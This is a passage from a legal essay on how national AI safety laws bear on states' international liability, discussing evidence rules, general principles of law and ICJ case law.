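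If claimants could use a country's safety law as an admission, the country that studied the risk most carefully would be the easiest to sue. Government lawyers might therefore advise against passing such a law, or advise legislators to leave out any findings about catastrophe, which would deprive the public of an honest explanation.

Staying silent would not protect a government very well, however, because the test is what it should have known, and the International Court of Justice expects states to seek the scientific information they need to assess a risk. A government that avoided the subject would have no law that could be used against it, but it would also have no evidence that it had taken care. For most governments, the value of a reasonable law as a defence should outweigh the risk that it will be treated as an admission.

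Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence addresses a similar problem. An injured person generally cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove that the owner was negligent, because owners might otherwise leave the danger in place. The court may still admit the repairs to show that a precaution was feasible, if the owner disputes this. An international tribunal could treat laws that a state passes after an incident the same way.

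This would not help a state that tried a precaution before any accident and then dropped it. It could be in a worse position than a state that never tried one, which might make governments wary of experimenting. Governments can reduce this risk by setting a review date and publishing their reasons if they end the measure. Some would probably still be discouraged, but a rule that let states abandon precautions without explanation would be worse for the countries at risk.

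### General principles of law

National laws can also contribute to international law without becoming custom. The Statute of the International Court of Justice lists "general principles of law" as a separate source, alongside treaties and custom. Lawyers usually find such a principle in national law by looking for an idea common to the world's main legal systems and then asking whether it can work between states. In Corfu Channel, for instance, the court relied on circumstantial evidence partly because all legal systems admit it.

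An argument from general principles of law is attractive because it does not require proof that legislators felt bound by international law. But a general principle must be common to very different legal systems, and too few countries have binding AI duties to establish one. A compute threshold is also too technical to be a principle. A broader principle, such as a duty to take exceptional care when creating exceptional dangers, is common enough. But lawyers could derive it from laws on explosives or dams without mentioning AI, and it would add little to the due diligence that states already owe.

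The AI laws would also be difficult to apply between states. They make a company answer to an authority that can fine it, and governments have no such authority above them. Turning a company's duty to notify its regulator into a government's duty to notify its neighbours would mean inventing most of the rule.

The climate opinion shows that the International Court of Justice is careful about carrying principles from national law into international law. Many national laws reflect the polluter-pays principle, mostly by making companies strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault, for particular hazardous activities. The court acknowledged these laws but declined to apply the principle, partly because states have not accepted that it applies directly between them without a treaty.
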